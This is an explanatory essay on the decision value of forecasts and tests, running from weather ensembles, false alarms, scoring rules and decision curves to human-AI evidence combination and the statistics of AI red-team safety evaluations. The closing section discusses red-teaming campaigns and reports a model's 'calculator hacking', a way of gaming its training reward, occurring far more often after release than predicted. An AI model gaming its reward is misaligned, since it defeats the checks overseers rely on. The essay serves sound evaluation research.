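Palmer and Richardson found a similar gap for rain of more than 5 mm in Europe in the summer of 2014, four and six days ahead, even though the single forecast came from a higher-resolution model. Such comparisons make users treat the single forecast as a plain yes or no, but forecasters can also use its past errors to attach probabilities to it. Palmer and Richardson report that this increases its value, but that the ensemble still does better in the medium range. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* reports that the ensemble was again worth more to a wider range of users, this time for forecasts of unusually warm air seven days ahead in the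 winter of 2021–22.

A fair test should also account for the computing each forecast takes, and should not choose users' thresholds with hindsight. In *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) compared an ensemble of 14 coarse runs of a US model with a single run at twice the resolution. Each option took roughly ten times as much computing as one coarse run. They calibrated the ensemble on data from February 1999 and tested it on data from the following April to June, whereas some earlier studies had used the same data for both. The events were typical or unusual values of air pressure patterns, divided into ten equally likely bands. One day ahead, the ensemble was worth more to most users, but not to those with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. Five days ahead, it was worth more to virtually everyone.

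The ensemble had negative value for users with very low cost-loss ratios. With 14 runs, the smallest nonzero probability it can give is 1 in 14, or about 7%, so users who should act on a 1% risk can't distinguish it from a smaller one. Richardson reports idealised calculations in which increasing an ensemble from 10 to 50 runs helped all users, while further increases mainly helped those with low ratios. For an event with a base rate of 1%, increasing the ensemble to several hundred runs could still help.

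Low ratios seem to be common among real users. The studies that Richardson cites give 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for choosing an aircraft's fuel load and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A yes/no forecast of ordinary rain would be a poor guide for such users, but many of them care about rarer events, for which value peaks at a lower ratio. For more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which had a base rate of 2%, the ensemble's value reached about 0.6 and was concentrated among users with low ratios.

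### When the probabilities are wrong

Users can rely on their own thresholds only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the frost forecaster announces 55% on nights when the chance of frost is 22%, and 1.5% on nights when it is 10%. Growers who take these figures at face value protect on exactly the nights that used to have warnings, and their relative values go back to −0.73, 0.60, 0.31 and −0.20. The forecaster can still tell the four kinds of night apart, so the whole loss comes from the wrong probabilities.

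Anyone with a record of past forecasts can correct the announced probabilities by looking up how often frost followed each one. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an event that occurs only 40% of the time when half of the ensemble's runs predict it. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.45 who believes the 50% pays 45 to avoid an average loss of 40, losing 5 on average each time. Changing the announced figure to 40% prevents this loss. The researchers found that such errors are generally consistent over time and easy to remove.

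A correction still has to work on future forecasts. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, warns that users may get less than a forecast's potential value if conditions change or if they chose their threshold from too few past cases. Having too few cases is a particular problem for rare events, since a forecaster may wait years for enough of them to check whether events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time.

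### Trust and false alarms

The calculations so far assume that people respond to every warning that warrants a response. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) drops this assumption. Roulston and Smith estimate that sending six villagers to the hillside for an hour costs \$60 and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth \$600, which gives a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. The shepherd boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings might then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three.

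If only a fraction $q$ of people respond to a warning, its average cost is $qC + (1-q)pL$. Roulston and Smith suppose that $q$ rises when the forecaster warns only at higher probabilities, because there are then fewer false alarms. In their simplest case, all forecast probabilities are equally common and $q$ equals the warning threshold $t$, so a forecaster who warns at 30% gets a 30% response. If protection costs almost nothing, the average cost per unit of loss is:

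$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2} + \frac{t^3}{2}$$

This is lowest at $t = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%. Users who always acted on warnings and had such cheap protection would want a warning at almost any level of risk. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. One possible justification is that users don't always act on warnings.

How much a higher threshold helps depends on the users and the event. Raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts average costs by more than half when the cost-loss ratio is 0.01, users are fairly tolerant and high-probability forecasts are frequent. For rare events and very intolerant users, the best threshold is higher still, but the saving is below 5% because these users respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give. Roulston and Smith think the Met Office's 60% threshold implies very intolerant users,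 in which case setting it that high gained little.

They assumed a relationship between false alarms and compliance without measuring it. Evidence from US tornado warnings is mixed. About 75% of these warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. This share differs from $F$. In the frost example, $F$ is 10%, but 56% of warnings are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a 2009 study by Simmons and Sutter, used regional differences in this share to test for an effect on casualties. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes their conclusion that more false alarms in an area's recent past significantly increase deaths and injuries.

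*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of tornado warnings in a county that were false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action. It also didn't correlate with what residents believed the share to be, and they generally thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Casualties are a better measure than survey answers of what people do in a tornado, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The survey results cast doubt on the idea that residents keep count of false alarms and adjust their responses to match.

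Laboratory experiments can control false alarms directly. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played 100 rounds of a cost-loss game for money. Each student had a fixed cost of either 25 or 75 tokens, and in each round could pay it or risk losing 100. The chance of a loss averaged 50%. Some students saw each round's probability of loss, some saw only a recommendation to pay or take the risk, some saw both and some saw neither. The recommendations were based on each student's own cost-loss ratio, so a student who always followed them would do as well as one who used the probabilities perfectly.

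Recommendations were better at keeping the students with the action that was right without a forecast, while probabilities were better at getting them to switch when they should. Recommendations to switch were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, which Bolton and Katok attribute to the false certainty of recommendations. Showing both captured most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the recommendation worked was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

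People may also misjudge a forecast because they have only their own experience to go on. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (Millner, 2009) models users who don't know how good a forecast is and decide whether to use it by reinforcement learning, repeating choices that have worked well for them. These users get a lower relative value than the standard calculation gives, and the shortfall is greatest for intermediate cost-loss ratios and forecasts of intermediate skill. Because the users are modelled, the result can suggest where better information about a forecast's record would help most, but not how much real users lose.

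### Average losses and bad months

Relative value depends only on average costs. A business that would go bankrupt after two unprotected losses in a month may reasonably pay more on average to make such months less likely. Stephenson therefore calculates the variance of the total loss over a series of forecasts as well as its mean.

In his example, a forecaster makes 30 daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs on one day in 30. An unprotected event causes a loss of 1, and protection costs 0.1. The forecaster can catch more events by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm rate of 0.08 minimises the average loss, but a rate of 0.23 minimises Value-at-Risk, the level that the total loss has only a small, chosen chance of exceeding.

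| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Average monthly loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

Stephenson's formulas give the losses in the table. The extra warnings use up almost all of the average saving over never protecting, but they make a very bad month much less likely. That lower risk is a reason to warn more often than the cost-loss ratio suggests, whereas Roulston and Smith's concern about compliance is a reason to warn less often. Stephenson assumes that events are independent, but hazards such as extreme heat often come on several days in a row, which generally increases the variance and strengthens the case for extra warnings.

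## Comparing forecasts across users and against what they already know

If a weather service can afford only one of two forecasts, its users may disagree about which one they want, because a forecast's relative value depends on each user's cost-loss ratio. But sometimes one forecast is better for every user. In 1951, the American statistician David Blackwell proved exactly when this happens, and he generalised the result in 1953.

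### When one signal is better for everyone

Blackwell's theorem concerns two signals about the same unknown state. Signal A is worth at least as much as signal B to every decision-maker, whatever their prior and payoffs, if and only if B is a garbling of A. B is a garbling of A if someone who saw only A's results could produce a signal with B's error rates by altering those results at random.

Suppose a clerk passes on the results of the release test and reports the wrong one 10% of the time. This lowers the sensitivity from 80% to 74% and the specificity from 90% to 82%. At a 10% prior, the value drops from 4.1 to about 2.2. No developer could do better with the clerk's version than with the original results, because a developer with the original results could always add the same errors. By the theorem, if B is not a garbling of A, some decision-maker would do better with B than with A.

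Merging results is another kind of garbling. The yes/no frost warnings merged the 1% and 10% nights into "no frost" and the 22% and 80% nights into "frost", so no grower was worse off when the forecaster started publishing calibrated probabilities.

For two yes/no tests, test A is at least as useful as test B to everyone if A's flags are at least as strong evidence of danger as B's and its passes are at least as strong evidence of safety. Often neither test meets both conditions. The table compares a sensitive test with a specific one, using the payoffs from the release example.

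| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Specificity | 60% | 95% |
| A flag multiplies the odds of danger by | 2.4 | 12 |
| A pass divides the odds of danger by | 12 | 2.4 |
| Value at a 10% prior | 4.40 | 0.55 |
| Value at a 2% prior | 0 | 1.91 |

A developer that sees a 10% chance that its system is unsafe would hold it back without a test, so it needs a pass convincing enough to justify release. Only the sensitive test provides one. At 2%, the developer would release without a test, so it needs a flag convincing enough to justify holding the system back. Adding noise can't turn either test into the other. For example, randomly ignoring seven of every eight flags from the sensitive test would cut its false alarms from 40% of safe systems to 5%, but the test would then catch only 12% of unsafe systems.

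The release test can't be ranked against either of the other two signals. Its flags multiply the odds by 8 and its passes divide them by 4.5, and both figures fall between those of the other two. Most pairs of signals can't be ranked, so anyone who wants a complete ranking has to decide which users matter.

### Scoring rules as averages over users

Forecasters usually compare forecasts with a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Another is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

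These formulas seem to have nothing to do with decisions, but every proper score is a weighted average of the losses of users with different cost-loss ratios. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and to Schervish (1989). Take a user with a cost-loss ratio of $\theta$ who protects whenever the forecast probability $p$ is above $\theta$, and set the potential loss to 1. Compared with a user who has perfect forecasts, this one loses

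$$S_\theta(p,y) = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if } p > \theta \text{ and the event does not happen } (y=0)\\ 1-\theta & \text{if } p \le \theta \text{ and the event happens } (y=1)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A missed event costs $1-\theta$ rather than 1 because the user would have paid $\theta$ for protection anyway. Every proper score is then, apart from technical conditions, a sum of these losses with some non-negative weight $w(\theta)$ on each ratio:

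$$S(p,y) = \int_0^1 S_\theta(p,y)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The Brier score has a weight of 2 at every ratio. If the forecaster says 30% and there is no frost, for example, all the growers with ratios below 0.3 have protected for nothing. Adding up twice their losses gives 0.09, which is 0.3 squared. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss of a population of users spread evenly from 0 to 1. (Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, leave out the factor of two, which makes no difference to rankings.)

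Log loss has a weight of $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, so a user with a ratio of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with a ratio of 0.5. A signal's value under log loss equals the average uncertainty it removes (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*). Measuring a test's informativeness in bits, or ranking questions by how far their answers would move beliefs, therefore also favours some users over others.

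Accuracy gives weight to only one ratio, 0.5, where a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss, but the developer in the release example has a ratio of 0.048. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. They found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, where more than half of the papers that tested yes/no classifiers used it. Fewer than 15% used a proper score.

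### How a better score can hide a worse forecast

An even spread of users is a poor match for most real decisions. The frost forecaster from the previous section gives probabilities of 1%, 10%, 22% and 80%, and has a Brier score of 0.054. Suppose a rival identifies 600 frost-free nights in 1,000, but can't tell the other 400 apart and gives each a 25% chance of frost. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the rival's Brier score is 0.075, which is 38% worse.

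| C/L | V, original forecast | V, rival forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0 |

The rival forecast is better for every user with a cost-loss ratio below 0.125. The Brier score gives those users little weight because they cover only an eighth of the range, but none of the ratios Richardson cites for real users is above 0.125. Log loss gives users with low ratios more weight and narrows the rival's deficit to 16%, but it still ranks the rival lower, so an orchard owner who chose by either score would pick the wrong forecast.

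Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecast's average loss against $\theta$, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast does at least as well on every proper score, so no one has to choose the weights. The curves for the two frost forecasts cross at 0.125. This comparison agrees with Blackwell's theorem when both forecasts are calibrated. Otherwise the two can disagree, because Blackwell's theorem applies to users who make the best use of each signal, while the diagram shows the average losses of users who take the stated probabilities at face value.

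A service that knows roughly what thresholds its users have can average over only those thresholds. To do this, Flores and colleagues raise every forecast below the chosen range to its lower limit and reduce every forecast above it to its upper limit. They then compute the Brier score, subtract the score perfect forecasts would get after the same treatment, and divide by the width of the range. This works because users with thresholds between 5% and 20%, for example, would act the same on a forecast of 60% as on one of 90%.

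They tried it on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors disagree about the risk at which to prescribe a preventive drug, tamoxifen, and published thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. Three of the models had a Brier score of 0.0263. The fourth, which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind, scored 0.0415, by far the worst, yet its average loss between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower than the others'. The case shows that the ranking can reverse, but because they built the fourth model for these thresholds, it doesn't show how often this would happen with models built without that range in mind.

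### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers have their own way to show how a model performs at different thresholds, called decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted something more relevant to patients than the usual statistical measures, but less unwieldy than a full decision analysis. The researcher picks a threshold probability $p_t$, the lowest risk at which treatment is justified, and calculates the net benefit of treating everyone whose predicted risk is at least that high:

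$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

$TP$ is the number of sick patients treated (true positives), $FP$ the number of healthy patients treated (false positives) and $N$ the number of patients. The threshold determines how much a false positive counts. A doctor whose threshold is a 10% risk is willing to treat nine healthy patients to reach one sick one, so each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the formula to Peirce, who multiplied true positives by a profit and false positives by a loss. After dividing by the profit, one only has to specify the ratio of loss to profit.

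Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a test flags 70 of them, along with 90 healthy patients. These are the same counts as in the frost warnings. At a 10% threshold, the net benefit is 0.07 − 0.09 × 1/9, or 0.06. At 50%, each false positive offsets one true positive, and the net benefit is −0.02.

| Threshold | Treat those flagged | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
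| 2% | 0.068 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.031 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.020 | −0.800 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these columns against the threshold. The test is useful only where its curve is above the other two, so here a doctor with a 2% threshold should treat everyone and one with a 50% threshold should treat no one.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.06 is as good as treating 60 sick patients in every 1,000 and no healthy ones. The formula leaves out the cost of the test, but this is easy to add. At a 10% threshold, the test is worth running if 17 tests cost less than the benefit of treating one sick patient.

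Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, point out that this is only the net benefit for the treated and distinguish it from a net benefit for the untreated. The two measures have different scales, but they rank models in the same order at any given threshold.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) say in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that a major advantage of decision curves is that researchers can draw them without outside data on costs or patients' preferences. But a doctor needs a threshold to read the curve, and the threshold depends on those costs and preferences. The researcher can leave the choice of threshold to the doctor, much as a probability forecast lets each grower choose when to protect crops. The curve doesn't help doctors choose well, and in tuberculosis their thresholds were about ten times the calculated ones.

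A curve can also overstate a model's value if researchers draw it from the same patients they used to build the model. In simulations, Vickers and colleagues found that the best correction was repeated tenfold cross-validation. In this method, researchers split the data into ten parts, build a model on nine and test it on the tenth. They do this for each part in turn, then repeat the whole process with new splits.

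A longer-running dispute concerns whether to use decision curves or the Brier score. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that the Brier score is a poor guide to clinical value because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues agree that the range of thresholds is a problem but argue that this is no reason to give up scoring rules. They repeated the 2017 comparison with a Brier score limited to plausible thresholds, and it ranked the tests in much the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold.

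They have an objection of their own to decision curves, which is that heights at different thresholds are not comparable. Net benefit treats the benefit of a true positive as the same for all patients, but patients with different thresholds usually differ in how much they mind the treatment, and sick patients have to go through it too. An average of net benefit over several thresholds therefore has no clear meaning. Their solution is to use the loss relative to perfect forecasts, $R$, which is related to net benefit at threshold $c$ by

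$$\text{Net benefit}(c) = \pi - \frac{R(c)}{1-c}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. The factor $1/(1-c)$ means that a plain average of net benefit gives extra weight to high thresholds. This matters little in the breast cancer case, where the factor goes from 1.02 to 1.03, but it doubles between thresholds of 0% and 50%. Their alternative has an assumption of its own, that missing a case is equally bad for every patient.

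### What a signal adds to existing judgment

All of these measures compare a forecast with the base rate or with doing the same thing every time. But a radiologist has an opinion about an X-ray before seeing a model's prediction, so the model is useful only if it improves on that opinion.

Suppose the developer in the release example, with its 10% prior, already has a reviewer who is exactly as reliable as the release test. Acting on either one alone is worth 4.1. If their errors are independent, the developer should release only when both pass the system, which is worth 6.49, so the test adds 2.39 to what the reviewer already provides. If they rely on the same evidence and always agree, the test adds nothing.

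Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, give a general definition of this added value. Let $R(\cdot)$ be the expected payoff of someone who makes the best possible use of a set of signals. If $D$ is the decisions that people (or an AI system) already make and $V$ is a new signal, the added value is

$$R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

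This is the EVSI formula with the existing decisions added to both sides. Any information people use should affect their decisions, so an analyst can measure what they know without asking what they looked at. To estimate the added value, the analyst trains one model to predict the truth from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. The analyst then finds the best action under each prediction and averages the difference in payoff over the recorded cases.

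A signal's value on its own can be a very bad guide to what it adds to other evidence. Guo and colleagues give the example of predicting whether two coin tosses match. Either toss alone is worthless, but someone who has seen one can learn the answer from the other. A signal that is better for everyone in Blackwell's sense may therefore still be the worse choice for someone who already has other evidence.

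The researchers tested the measure on 421 people who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person guessed 12 prices from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing a model's predictions. Two of the features had meaningless labels, such as "Feature X", so people could learn little from them. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that both models had an average error of about 14%. The first model's added value was 4.6% of the price, compared with 2.0% for the second.

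People's errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with the first model and 6.0 with the second, a much smaller difference than the one between the models' added values. Both reductions were larger than the added value. This can happen because added value is measured against the best possible use of people's guesses, while the people themselves also made mistakes that either model could correct.

Some participants also saw a new kind of explanation, which highlighted the features that gave the model's prediction its added value. With the first model, these people cut their errors by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for those who saw only a standard explanation and 6.0 for those who saw none. With the second model, people who saw the highlighting cut their errors by only 5.3 points. The averages imply that people without the highlighting did slightly better with the second model, cutting their errors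 by about 6.3 points, compared with 5.9 with the first (assuming that all three explanation groups count equally). In this experiment, then, the model with more added value helped people more only when they could also see which features that value came from.

Guo and colleagues applied the same measure to existing data on deepfakes, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine. A model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. Judgments made with the model's help contained only about 30%, so people lost more than half of the value the predictions could have given them. On chest X-rays, radiologists' written reports combined with the predictions of any of the five models tested contained more value than either alone. This result shows only the models' potential value to radiologists, because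 no radiologist in the data used them.

A signal may add little value because it is irrelevant or because people already have the information it provides. Low added value doesn't prove that they used the signal, since they might have learned the same thing from another source.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Added value assumes that people correctly combine the new signal with what they already know. To do that, they need to know how much the two overlap. Amin and colleagues study the effects of correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent.

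In one example, 0.1% of patients have a disease. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If the two make independent errors, flags from both raise it to 83.1%, which could justify treatment when neither flag alone would.

Now suppose both rely on the same X-ray and always agree. The second flag provides no new evidence, so the probability that the patient is sick is still 6.5%, but a doctor who assumes the flags are independent believes it is 83.1%. If she treats everyone she believes is more than 50% likely to be sick, then out of 100,000 patients she will treat 70 sick ones and 999 healthy ones. Without the AI system, she would have treated none of them.

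Amin and colleagues prove that, for common measures of error including squared error, the benefit of an AI system's advice equals its added value minus a penalty for misusing it. They then calculate both parts in a model where the person and the system each average many small clues about an unknown number. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. Precision, $\tau$, is one divided by the variance of the error, so it increases with the number of clues. Write $\tau_0$ for the precision of the prior, $\tau_H$ for the person's, $\tau_A$ for the system's and $T$ for the sum of all three. A person who ignores the overlap then has an expected squared error of

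$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + 2\lambda\,\frac{\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

If the evidence were independent, the error would be $1/T$. The second term in the brackets is the proportion by which overlap raises this error, both because there is less new information and because the shared information is counted twice. Suppose the prior and the person each have a precision of 1 and the system has a precision of 0.5. The person's expected error without the system is then 0.5.

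| Overlap | Error if the person allows for overlap | Error if the person ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 50% | 0.467 | 0.480 |
| 80% | 0.493 | 0.528 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.560 |

With an overlap of 80%, the advice is worth 0.007 to someone who uses it correctly, but misusing it loses 0.035, so anyone who misuses it would be better off without it. Below an overlap of 50%, advice helps even a person who ignores the overlap, however weak the system is. Above 50%, it helps that person only if the system's precision is greater than $(\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$.

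A precise enough system does better alone than with a person who double counts shared evidence. With a 50% overlap and the same precisions for the prior and the person, this happens once the system is about 1.4 times as precise as the person. If people combined the evidence correctly, the system would never do better alone.

These are theoretical results. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people neglected correlation, but they did not measure the overlap in any real job, and the penalty would be smaller for a person who only partly ignores it. In their model, a better system that draws more clues from the same pool doesn't have less overlap, because it picks up information people already have and information they don't in roughly the same proportions. Giving it a source of data that people don't have would reduce the overlap.

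They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that separate new information from what people already know. The highlighting in the house-price experiment did something similar, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether it worked by reducing double counting.

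## How much a pre-deployment safety test can establish

The release test has known error rates, but a developer that tests an AI system for a rare harm often has only a record of trials without failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence such a record provides. The paper is a single-author preprint from the laboratory of the security company APIsec, but its main results are short pieces of algebra that readers can check.

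### The evidence in a clean record

Kaur compares two hypotheses. An unsafe system produces a harmful output in a fraction $p$ of trials, and an acceptable one does so half as often. If the trials are independent, a system with harm rate $p$ gets through $n$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is therefore

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n \approx e^{-np/2}$$

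The strength of a test result as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. The developer multiplies the prior odds of danger by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 is no evidence and a lower one is better evidence of safety. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 trials and an acceptable one fails once in 2,000, a clean record on all 520 prompts has a ratio of 0.77. A developer that thought the system equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would lower the probability of danger only from 50% to 44%.

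How low the ratio must be depends on the stakes. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one, and let $O$ be the prior odds of danger. Releasing is the better choice once the odds are down to $1/L$, so the developer needs a ratio of at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O}$$

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01. In the release example, $L$ is 20 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, so $\tau$ is 0.45. The table shows how many trials would be enough if none produced a failure.

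| Harm rate of an unsafe system | Trials needed, $L$ = 100 and even odds | Trials needed, release example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 159 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 1,596 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 15,969 |

A pass on the release test has a ratio of 0.22, about the same as 3,000 trials without an occurrence of a harm that has a rate of 1 in 1,000.

A developer can also report a clean record as an upper limit on the harm rate. After $n$ clean trials, the limit is about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 520 clean trials it is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. That is useful for common harms but of little use for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would get through all 520 trials 59% of the time. Sampling becomes impractical when the failure rate must be extremely low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a rate of one in a billion by sampling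 alone would take about three billion runs, all of them successful. A developer could need fewer runs if it can prove that the program works on most inputs and sample only from the rest.

### When no result is good enough

Zero failures is the best result a test of this kind can give, since each failure roughly doubles the odds of danger compared with a clean record. If a clean record would not change a decision to hold, no other result would either. In the release example, 520 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 lower the probability of danger from 10% to 7.9%. That is still above the 4.76% threshold for release, so the developer would hold whatever the test result, and the test has no value for the decision.

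The same 520 trials have a small value, 0.11, to a developer that puts the probability of danger at 2% before testing and would release without a test. Two failures would raise that probability to 5.9% and lead the developer to hold the release. All of the test's value comes from the failures it might find.

Kaur assumes that 100,000 trials is the most anyone could feasibly run. With that limit, no clean record can reach a ratio of 0.01 if an unsafe system's harm rate is below about 1 in 11,000. Kaur concludes that for such harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Without that evidence, the decision remains the one the prior supported.

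Kaur also argues that when harms are more common, a clean result can be strong evidence, even stronger than a single failure. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean record on 520 prompts lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 14, while exactly one failure lowers them by a factor of 7. Even one failure is reassuring here because an unsafe system would fail about five times on average. The comparison therefore does not show that a clean record can cancel out a worrying failure.

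### What counts as an acceptable system

These numbers assume that an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one, and they depend heavily on that assumption. With it, the developer needs 9,204 clean trials for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a required ratio of 0.01. If acceptable systems never fail, the developer needs only 4,603. If they fail 90% as often as unsafe ones, it needs about 46,000.

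Under the half-rate hypothesis, a system that fails on average once in 2,000 trials is acceptable, but it has only a 1% chance of getting through 9,204 trials without a failure. A developer that required zero failures in that many trials would therefore hold back 99% of these acceptable systems.

The solution is to count failures and allow some. Suppose the developer in the release example runs 10,000 trials, with harm rates of 1 in 1,000 for unsafe systems and 1 in 2,000 for acceptable ones. Releasing only if there are no failures is worth 0.06, while releasing if there are six or fewer is worth 4.26. The second rule is worth slightly more than the original release test because it passes 76% of acceptable systems and stops 87% of unsafe ones.

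For some harms, no developer would accept even half the rate, or any rate it could measure. The useful comparison is then between an unsafe system and one that almost never fails, and it is sensible to require a test with no failures. A developer's actual beliefs would also cover many possible rates instead of two, so a full calculation would average over them.

### Trials that are not independent

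Benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts written from a few templates, and a system that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide because the formula was derived for variances, but any positive correlation makes a clean record weaker evidence.

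Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts can lead to a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

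If an expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous reply, all hundred count as one trial. A second trial requires a different operator, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over.

### Test inputs that differ from use

A test cannot detect a harm that occurs only on inputs it leaves out, even with a million independent trials. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 for text similarity with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks might still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

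One remedy is to test on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to predict its rate after release. When a rate later changed by at least half, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of harmful content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

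Assuming that each rate would stay the same was a much stronger baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, it did better for 8, though a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward that a model gets in training. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behave. They estimate that without those differences, no prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

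### Better elicitation instead of more prompts

A prompt that rarely causes harm in any system provides little evidence about which kind of system it is. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a testing procedure gets a harmful output from an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it gets one from an acceptable system. The ratio after $n$ independent attempts without success is then

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

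For the release test, $q_1$ is sensitivity and $q_0$ is one minus specificity. Kaur uses illustrative numbers to show how much the difference between $q_1$ and $q_0$ matters.

| Procedure | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Attempts | Ratio if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 520 | 0.77 |
| Campaign that separates the two kinds of system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Campaign that breaks both kinds | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 |

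Two kinds of red-team campaign can both succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but differ in how often they succeed against safe ones. If a campaign rarely breaks safe systems, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts. If it breaks nearly every system, safe or unsafe, five failed campaigns are slightly less informative than that. Readers therefore need to know a red team's success rate against safe systems as well as unsafe ones.

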